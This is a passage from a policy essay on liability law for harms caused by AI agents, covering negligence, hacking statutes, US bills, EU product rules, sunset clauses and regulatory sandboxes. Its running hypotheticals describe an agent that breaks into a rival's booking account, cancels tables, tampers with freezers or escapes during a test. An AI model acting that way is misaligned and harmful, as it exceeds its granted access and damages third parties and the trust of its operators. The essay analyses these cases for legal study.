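To prove causation, the owner must show that the agent cancelled the tables and that careful development or use would have prevented it. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) points out that it is often unclear whether harm came from substandard work or from the ordinary imperfection of a good system. He suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice, under which a patient can recover damages for a lost chance of avoiding harm. Suppose proper testing had a 40% chance of preventing the cancellations. Under the usual rule, the owner needs a probability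 above 50%, so she would get nothing. Under the malpractice rule, she would get 40% of her $12,000 loss, or $4,800. Many American courts apply this rule only in medical cases.

The last step is to establish the loss, which is easy to calculate here. The owner may still struggle to collect compensation, because the marketing firm may have little money and its insurance may exclude AI.

Employers are liable for their employees' wrongs even when the employers themselves were careful. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that this rule is hard to apply to AI agents, because it requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong and software has no legal duties to break. California's AB 316 does not fill the gap, because it removes a defence but the victim must still prove the rest of the case.

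### A hacking law written for people

If a person had broken into the booking account, prosecutors could have used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Victims can also sue under the Act in some cases, such as when their losses from the intrusion reach $5,000. But its hacking offences generally require someone to have intentionally entered a computer without permission. A court cannot convict a program, and neither the marketing firm, which only wanted bookings, nor the developer, which trained a general-purpose model, appears to have intended the break-in.

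As early as 1991, an appeals court considered a program that went further than its author wanted. Robert Morris, a graduate student, had released the program in 1988, and it spread across the internet and disabled thousands of computers. Morris argued that he had not meant to cause damage, but the court upheld his conviction because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. That reasoning does not apply to a developer who intended neither the access nor the damage.

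Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking laws in some cases (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). The statute still covers people who use agents to break in on purpose. Amazon could also invoke it against Perplexity, because Perplexity had built its shopping agent to log in to Amazon.

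### Should careful developers pay?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks these gaps are too large to leave to ordinary negligence. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his concern that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In longer academic work, Weil has argued for strict liability.

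Weil would add punitive damages for risks too large for any company to cover. Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $100 million, but the developer would go bankrupt long before paying for the disaster, so liability for the disaster itself deters too little. Suppose the system also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. Charging the developer an extra $1 billion after the smaller accident would raise its expected payment by $100 million, matching the expected cost of the disaster. To set that charge, a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

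Porcaro derives strict liability from an existing rule. American courts generally impose it on activities that remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care and that are not in common use. They impose it on blasting but not on driving. Porcaro argues that advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. That meets the first condition if courts accept damage to computer systems as a harm the rule covers. The second condition is a problem because businesses of all kinds now use agents. The Future of Life Institute's model bill avoids this problem by covering only catastrophic harm caused by the most powerful AI systems, so the restaurant owner would get nothing under it.

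Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. The history of cars supports his prediction, since the Rochester judge of 1900 excused the motorist partly because of the larger benefits expected from the new vehicles. Calo also thinks liability for negligence can push companies towards better testing, much as it has in computer security.

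Herbosch is more optimistic about existing law. He argues that agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume, and that developers are usually best placed to make them safer and spread the cost through their prices. He thinks users should be responsible when they knowingly take a risk, like a doctor who relies on a chatbot's diagnosis instead of medical training.

The main proposal in *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) is to class inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. A manufacturing defect makes one item differ from its design, like a cracked bottle, and the manufacturer is strictly liable for it. A design defect affects every item, and the victim generally has to show that the manufacturer could reasonably have made the product safer. Courts would otherwise usually treat an AI system's harmful output as a design defect, because it comes from training and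 not from a faulty component.

This adjustment would help someone harmed by a medical system trained on too few patients. It might do little for the restaurant owner, since an agent can learn harmful shortcuts from accurate data. Users' responsibility also matters less when the victim never chose to use the system, though Herbosch recognises that such victims need separate treatment. He was writing about the agents of 2025 and accepted that rapid progress might require deeper reform. The disclosures of 2026 make this qualification more important than it may have seemed then.

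Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence, but with larger changes. The article argues that a flexible rule suits models that can serve as speakers, tools and agents in almost any field, and that negligence better accounts for benefits to people other than the developer.

Suppose a model brings society $100 million in benefits, of which its developer earns $30 million, and unavoidably causes $40 million of harm. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so society would forgo a net gain of $60 million. Under negligence, a careful developer would release it and leave the victims with their losses. If the developer's $30 million were the only benefit, releasing the model would lose society $10 million. Strict liability would prevent the release, but negligence would still allow it. The choice between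 the two rules therefore depends partly on how much of a model's value its developer captures, which nobody can measure well.

Ramakrishnan wants judges to allow negligence claims for financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Judges should also let a jury decide the case without further proof of carelessness when a model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly falls short of what people can legitimately expect. These changes to negligence law would help the restaurant owner establish duty and breach, the two hardest parts of her claim. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

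The remaining disagreement is about who should bear the loss when a careful developer's agent still does harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger to third parties. The restaurant owner gains so little from the experiment that it is hard to see why she should pay for it. But ruling out negligence would leave other problems. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers that others need to know about, and concludes that governments or neutral experts must check models in advance.

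### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On 9 October the administration's new AI task force warned developers to report incidents immediately and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences.

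In March the White House had seemed more concerned with limiting liability. Its policy framework recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). The two positions are compatible because this recommendation concerns people who misuse a model, while the other position mostly concerns models that misbehave. But a court may face both a bad instruction and a badly behaved agent in the same case.

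The administration is relying on rules that courts have hardly developed. Eastland notes that few precedents establish who must pay for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers must be. California's November suit against the OpenAI Foundation could set a precedent, and a state can afford records and experts that a restaurant owner cannot. But a state suing over alleged cyberattacks is in a very different position from one person with a small loss, so the case would be an unusual source for a general rule.

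### Two proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would rewrite the hacking law. The bill covers both developers and operators (roughly the same people as deployers). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the most detailed published account of it. Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act aims to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

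| | Hawley–Murphy bill | Trahan's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Hacking | Harm caused by AI agents |
| Who could be liable | Operators and developers | Developers |
| Is reasonable care a defence? | In effect yes for developers; operators are liable for recklessness | No |
| Form in October 2026 | Announced bill | Discussion draft |

Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. No one would need to prove that the developer intended a break-in, but the restaurant owner would still have to argue about what was reasonable. Murphy wants executives to face possible prison sentences. Requiring fault is easier to defend for criminal penalties than for compensation, because few people think a careful engineer should go to prison for an accident.

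Trahan's draft would spare the owner that argument because, according to Stanciuc, it would make developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. She could also sue the developer if the marketing firm had no money.

Neither proposal was close to becoming law in October. Hawley's news release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill as "announced", while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced. Trahan released her proposal as a discussion draft on 7 October. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027.

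*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI firms and override state AI laws. Depending on the draft's wording, the duty could help people outside any contract, while the override could remove some of their state protection. An earlier discussion draft would impose a duty on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

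### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has done more to help people outside any contract claim for physical injuries than for financial losses. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, replaces a 1985 law. An injured outsider can claim as easily as a customer. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness, but they must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between the two.

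The directive makes that proof easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply. The court must also presume a defect if the victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. In most cases it can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

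In Europe, a diner with food poisoning might therefore have a good claim against the maker of the agent that tampered with the freezers. The restaurant owner with 200 cancelled tables would have no claim under the directive, which does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data that people do not use only for work. A developer also has a defence if it never put a product on the market or into service, so the directive may not apply to an agent that escapes during an internal test.

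A second law, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped with some of the remaining claims. It would have kept national rules on fault but let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in certain cases, presume a causal link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. The newsletter Material Tech presented the decision alongside other efforts to shield AI companies from liability. Outsiders with financial losses must now rely on national law, which differs from country to country.

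### Where the rules came from

Little of this law grew out of early uses of AI agents such as customer service and coding. The Commission proposed both directives two months before ChatGPT appeared, and the one that survived extends a general law on defective products. The limits on claims for financial loss came from older disputes about ships, pipes and bridges. American hacking law does reflect an early setting, but that setting was human intruders in the 1980s. This history counts against the idea that the first uses of AI agents lock in their rules, at least for harm to outsiders.

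The recent American bills mostly respond to harms that had already made the news. In 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin proposed applying product liability to AI systems, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* presented the bill as a way to protect children online. A year later, after the disclosures about agents, Hawley turned his attention to hacking. Ramakrishnan notes that legislators adjusting liability for AI developers have mostly had in mind alleged harms such as chatbot-related suicides.

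Rules made in response to a memorable incident can still have the fault that Schauer and Zeckhauser described, because the incident may not be typical. For example, an agent with legitimate access to a clinic's records could enter a fatal dose without hacking anything, and the Hawley–Murphy bill would probably not apply. Trahan's draft responds to the same public concern about agents, but it is broader and so less prone to this problem.

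The standard coding contract affects who bears the loss after an outsider wins a claim. Suppose the restaurant owner recovers $12,000 from the marketing firm, which pays its AI supplier $100 a month. If the supplier's terms cap its liability at twelve months' fees, the firm can recover at most $1,200 from the supplier and must bear the other $10,800, even if the supplier could have prevented the harm more cheaply. The Future of Life Institute objects to such contracts because they shift liability to smaller businesses that can do little to test or repair a model. Trahan's draft would let the owner sue the developer directly, so the cap would not limit her claim.

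## Ways to keep early rules open to change

Congress is considering liability rules for AI agents soon after the agents' first serious incidents. Because of Collingridge's dilemma, lawmakers cannot yet know which rules are right, but they can write rules that their successors can easily change.

### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. This shifts the burden of winning a vote from the people who want to change the rule to the people who want to keep it.

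Congress put an expiry date in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the nuclear industry must pay the public after an accident. At the time, private insurers would cover only $60 million per accident, so the Act added up to $500 million of government money and capped compensation at the total. The government could offer this cover to new reactors for only ten years, until 1 August 1967, according to *Senate Report 109-99*. Congress has since extended the Act five times, and it now runs until the end of 2065.

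Some of the earlier renewals changed the Act a great deal. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's money with contributions from the industry, so that after a large accident the owners of all large reactors would pay up to $5 million for each one. In 1988 it raised that limit to $63 million. By 2025 the limit was $158 million, according to Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). With 95 reactors contributing, and $500 million from the damaged plant's own insurance, the money available for one accident was about

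$500 million + 95 × $158 million = $15.5 billion.

A 5% surcharge could raise the money available to victims to $16.3 billion. Beyond that, they would depend on Congress. Because the industry wanted each renewal, the deadlines had let Congress demand larger contributions in return.

By 2024 Congress was asking for much less. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had recommended only modest changes to the Price-Anderson Act. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) describes how Congress then extended the Act for forty years by changing one number in the expiry date. Congress also made two smaller amendments. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear complains in *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* that there were no hearings.

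The threat of expiry was always weaker than it looked, because a reactor that already has cover keeps it for as long as it operates. A lapse affects only new reactors and contracts. Brown (2021), in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*, lists lapses between 1987 and 1988 and between 2002 and 2006. Abolishing the whole system would be much harder. Because of the Act, every property and liability insurance policy in the country excludes nuclear accidents, so insurers would have to rewrite even household policies. At every renewal, the industry can also argue that uncertainty about liability would stall the next reactors. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* makes this argument for advanced reactors.

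No American accident has yet tested whether the cap is too low. The costliest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million. But the Congressional Research Service notes that damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three reactors released radiation, have exceeded $90 billion. The limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

The ban on taxing internet access began as a three-year measure in 1998. It stopped state and local governments from adding sales tax to customers' monthly internet bills. The table is based on the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*.

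| When Congress renewed the ban | New end date | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | November 2003 | Nothing |
| 2004 | November 2007 | The ban now covered DSL (broadband over telephone lines) but not internet phone calls |
| 2007 | November 2014 | States that had repealed their taxes lost the right to bring them back |
| 2014 (twice) | December 2014, then October 2015 | Nothing |
| 2015 (three times) | 11 December 2015, 22 December 2015, then October 2016 | Nothing |
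| 2016 | None | States with older taxes had to stop collecting them in June 2020 |

The sunset clause worked as intended in 2004. Some states had begun taxing DSL as a telephone service, and Congress used the renewal deadline to settle the question. The five renewals of 2014 and 2015 changed only the expiration date, and legislators put most of them into spending bills that had to pass anyway.

Renewal had become the easier choice because letting the ban expire would by then have exposed many more people to a tax. Only about a quarter of American households had internet access at home in 1998, but most did by 2015. If a state had added a 7% sales tax to a bill of $60 a month, the customer would have paid about $50 more a year and known whom to blame. State and local governments gave up as much as $6.5 billion a year because of the ban, by one estimate, and much of that subsidy went to people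 who would have bought internet access anyway.

The same law shows that a temporary rule can expire even when states still rely on it. Thirteen states that already taxed internet access in 1998 received a temporary exemption from the ban. Seven still used it in 2016, collecting a combined $563 million a year, but Congress let it expire in 2020. Those states had much less political influence than the internet companies and nearly everyone who paid an internet bill.

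### Testing under supervision

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product on real customers while a regulator watches and relaxes some of the rules. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, opened an influential one in 2016. The FCA gave some firms restricted licences and could waive some of its own requirements, though not those in statute.

The FCA reviewed the programme in 2017. It had received 146 applications for the first two rounds and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to test. About 90% of the firms in the first round were continuing towards a wider launch. This is weak evidence that the sandbox helped them, because the FCA had chosen about a third of the applicants and its review did not compare them with similar firms outside the sandbox.

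Giulio Cornelli and three other economists made such a comparison in 2020 for the Bank for International Settlements. They found that after entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital than firms that had not entered, and their probability of raising capital rose by half. The sandbox seems to have helped young firms find investors. Neither evaluation establishes that the sandbox led to better rules or protected customers.

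Utah has applied the idea to AI in any industry. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can agree to relax a rule temporarily for one product, but only if the agency that enforces the rule consents, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its first agreements covered a mental health app that schools could offer to teenagers and software for diagnosing dental conditions, according to the National Law Review. The office had agreed to at least seven pilots by October 2026.

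The most disputed pilot began in January 2026, when the company Doctronic started using AI to renew prescriptions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law did not allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene. The system covers nearly 200 common medicines. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs, and it must pass difficult cases to a doctor.

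The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases for the state's prescription renewal pilot. At first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. If the system proves safe, doctors will review renewals soon after the system issues them, and eventually they will check only a random sample. The letter responded to the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had demanded that the state suspend the programme at once. Eleven of the board's fourteen members signed the demand and complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it was running. The state refused the next day, pointing out that doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

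A pilot like this may not show lawmakers what will happen when everyone uses the technology. Its patients have chosen to deal with an AI system, and Doctronic sends the state detailed reports every month, but later patients may have less choice and later companies may be less careful. The measure of success also depends on the reviewing doctors. If they approve renewals as readily as Claude Code's users approve its requests, a high rate of agreement will be weak evidence of safety.

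Pilots are also too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose one handles 1,000 renewals without a serious error. If the true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no errors would be

0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05,

so the pilot cannot confidently rule out a rate of nearly 0.3%. At a million renewals a year, that would be almost 3,000 serious errors. This calculation also assumes that the later cases are no harder than the first thousand.

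The sandbox quickly moved on to harder cases. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Utah added three pilots in October, one of which involves first prescriptions for acne, the kind of decision Doctronic's agreement forbids. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) notes that the state's two best-known hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, were among those that signed agreements.

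On 24 November Utah's office published a draft law for clinical AI in general. A sandbox is supposed to lead to legislation, and the office has to recommend some to the legislature every year. But the draft covers systems that diagnose and treat patients, when the acne pilot was less than two months old and Doctronic had only renewed prescriptions that doctors had already written. The office calls the draft "not set in stone" and has asked for comments.

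### Rules confined to one use

Lawmakers can also limit the damage from an early mistake by writing a rule that covers only the use they have studied. In 2025 Utah passed a law for mental health chatbots that, among other things, forbids suppliers to choose advertisements based on what a user has typed (Future of Privacy Forum, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, 2025). Because the law covers only these chatbots, a mistake in it would not affect shopping assistants or coding agents.

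Narrow rules can also fade away without a vote. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) credit the legal scholar Paul Ohm with the point that a law about telephones stops mattering as people move to the internet. Such a rule ends when the technology changes, which is better timing than a date legislators picked years earlier. But some narrow rules stay in force after the technology changes. A New York law still in force in 2019 required public passenger elevators to have a seat for the operator.

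A narrow rule leaves some similar cases uncovered. Utah's chatbot law, for example, might not apply when someone confides in a general-purpose assistant that nobody presents as a therapist. Crootof and Ard separate three questions that people tend to mix up in such cases: whether the existing law applies to the assistant, whether applying it would achieve what the legislature wanted, and whether a court, an agency or the legislature should decide. A judge who considers only a rule's wording may extend it to a product for which it makes no sense.

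Crootof and Ard find that lawyers overwhelmingly prefer to fill gaps by stretching old law, which takes less effort than making new law and feels familiar. Submarine warfare is their best example of the danger. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 applied the rules for surface warships to submarines, which were therefore forbidden to sink a merchant ship until its passengers and crew were safe, even though a submarine has no room to take them aboard. Navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, yet the treaties still technically bind the countries that signed them.

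New law can fit the technology better, but it gives organised interests a chance to write it. In 2013, after intensive lobbying, California created a separate category for companies like Uber and Lyft, with fewer obligations than taxi firms. Other states and countries soon copied it, so a rule written for one new use can still spread.

### Rules defined by risk or function

A rule that names a danger or a task, instead of a product, should need less updating. Crootof and Ard imagine a park that could ban a particular rifle, all guns, all weapons, or any activity that might hurt someone. Each version covers more future inventions than the one before, but it also leaves visitors less sure what they may do. The broadest version might ban flying a drone or playing cricket, depending on who enforces it.

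Rwanda's drone regulations avoid some of this vagueness by requiring a measurable result. For example, a regulator might require a drone to stop within a certain number of seconds and let the company decide how. The EU's risk-based drone categories also avoid naming a particular use.

Utah's draft law classifies clinical AI by what the system does before a clinician decides, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026):

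| Class | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides |
| Directive | Acts before a provider reviews the action, under an approved written protocol |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review |

Under the draft, a product could move from one class to another as a clinic gave it more autonomy, and the rules would change with it. This is an improvement on a law about "chatbots". The draft also defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient, so approving a batch of renewals without reading them should not count.

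But regulators still have to foresee which risks matter. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment and education. A marketing agent that wins bookings for a restaurant falls outside all eight, even if it might break into a rival's account to win them. The European Commission can add uses within the existing areas, but adding a new area requires new legislation.

Broad wording can also hide an old assumption. Crootof and Ard cite rules requiring truck drivers to take regular rest stops, which are pointless for a truck that drives itself. They add that a broad but ineffective rule can be harder to fix than a gap in the law, because legislators believe they have already dealt with the problem and don't want to reopen old compromises.

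### The case for stable rules

All of these designs make the law less predictable, which can hurt both companies and injured people. A nuclear plant can take a decade to build and run for sixty years, so few companies would start one if their liability might change halfway through. That is a good reason to let existing reactors keep their cover. Injured people also benefit from settled rules, since clear claims rarely need a trial. After each revision, somebody has to pay for the lawsuits that establish what the new wording means.

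Repeated review also gives lobbyists more chances to remove a rule. Suppose an industry has a 10% chance of getting a safety rule repealed each time it comes up for renewal. With a vote every three years, there are ten votes in thirty years, and the rule's chance of surviving them all is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With a vote every ten years, there are three votes, and the chance is about 73%. Real votes are not independent, as this calculation assumes, but an industry that loses one vote can usually try again.

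When a rule is too weak, the people it is meant to protect often can't get it strengthened. Crootof and Ard explain that when a technology's harms are spread over the whole public, each person has too little at stake to organise, while the companies that profit have a strong reason to. Health researchers recognised the dangers of leaded petrol in the 1920s, but the industry held off regulation for more than fifty years. A rule that is too strict is more likely to be corrected, because the companies it holds back will gather evidence that their product is safe. This is only a tendency, because strict rules can also harm people who are too scattered to organise, such as patients who would have benefited from a delayed treatment.

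This is a reason to put expiry dates on immunities and liability caps more readily than on protections. If a legislature is deadlocked when a liability cap expires, ordinary liability returns, and the industry has the motive and the money to ask for a new cap. Price-Anderson suggests that it will usually get one, though it may have to make concessions. If a safety rule expires in the same deadlock, the people it protected may not notice until someone is hurt. Under the Senate bill to end Section 230 after two years, internet companies would have to ask for new immunity.
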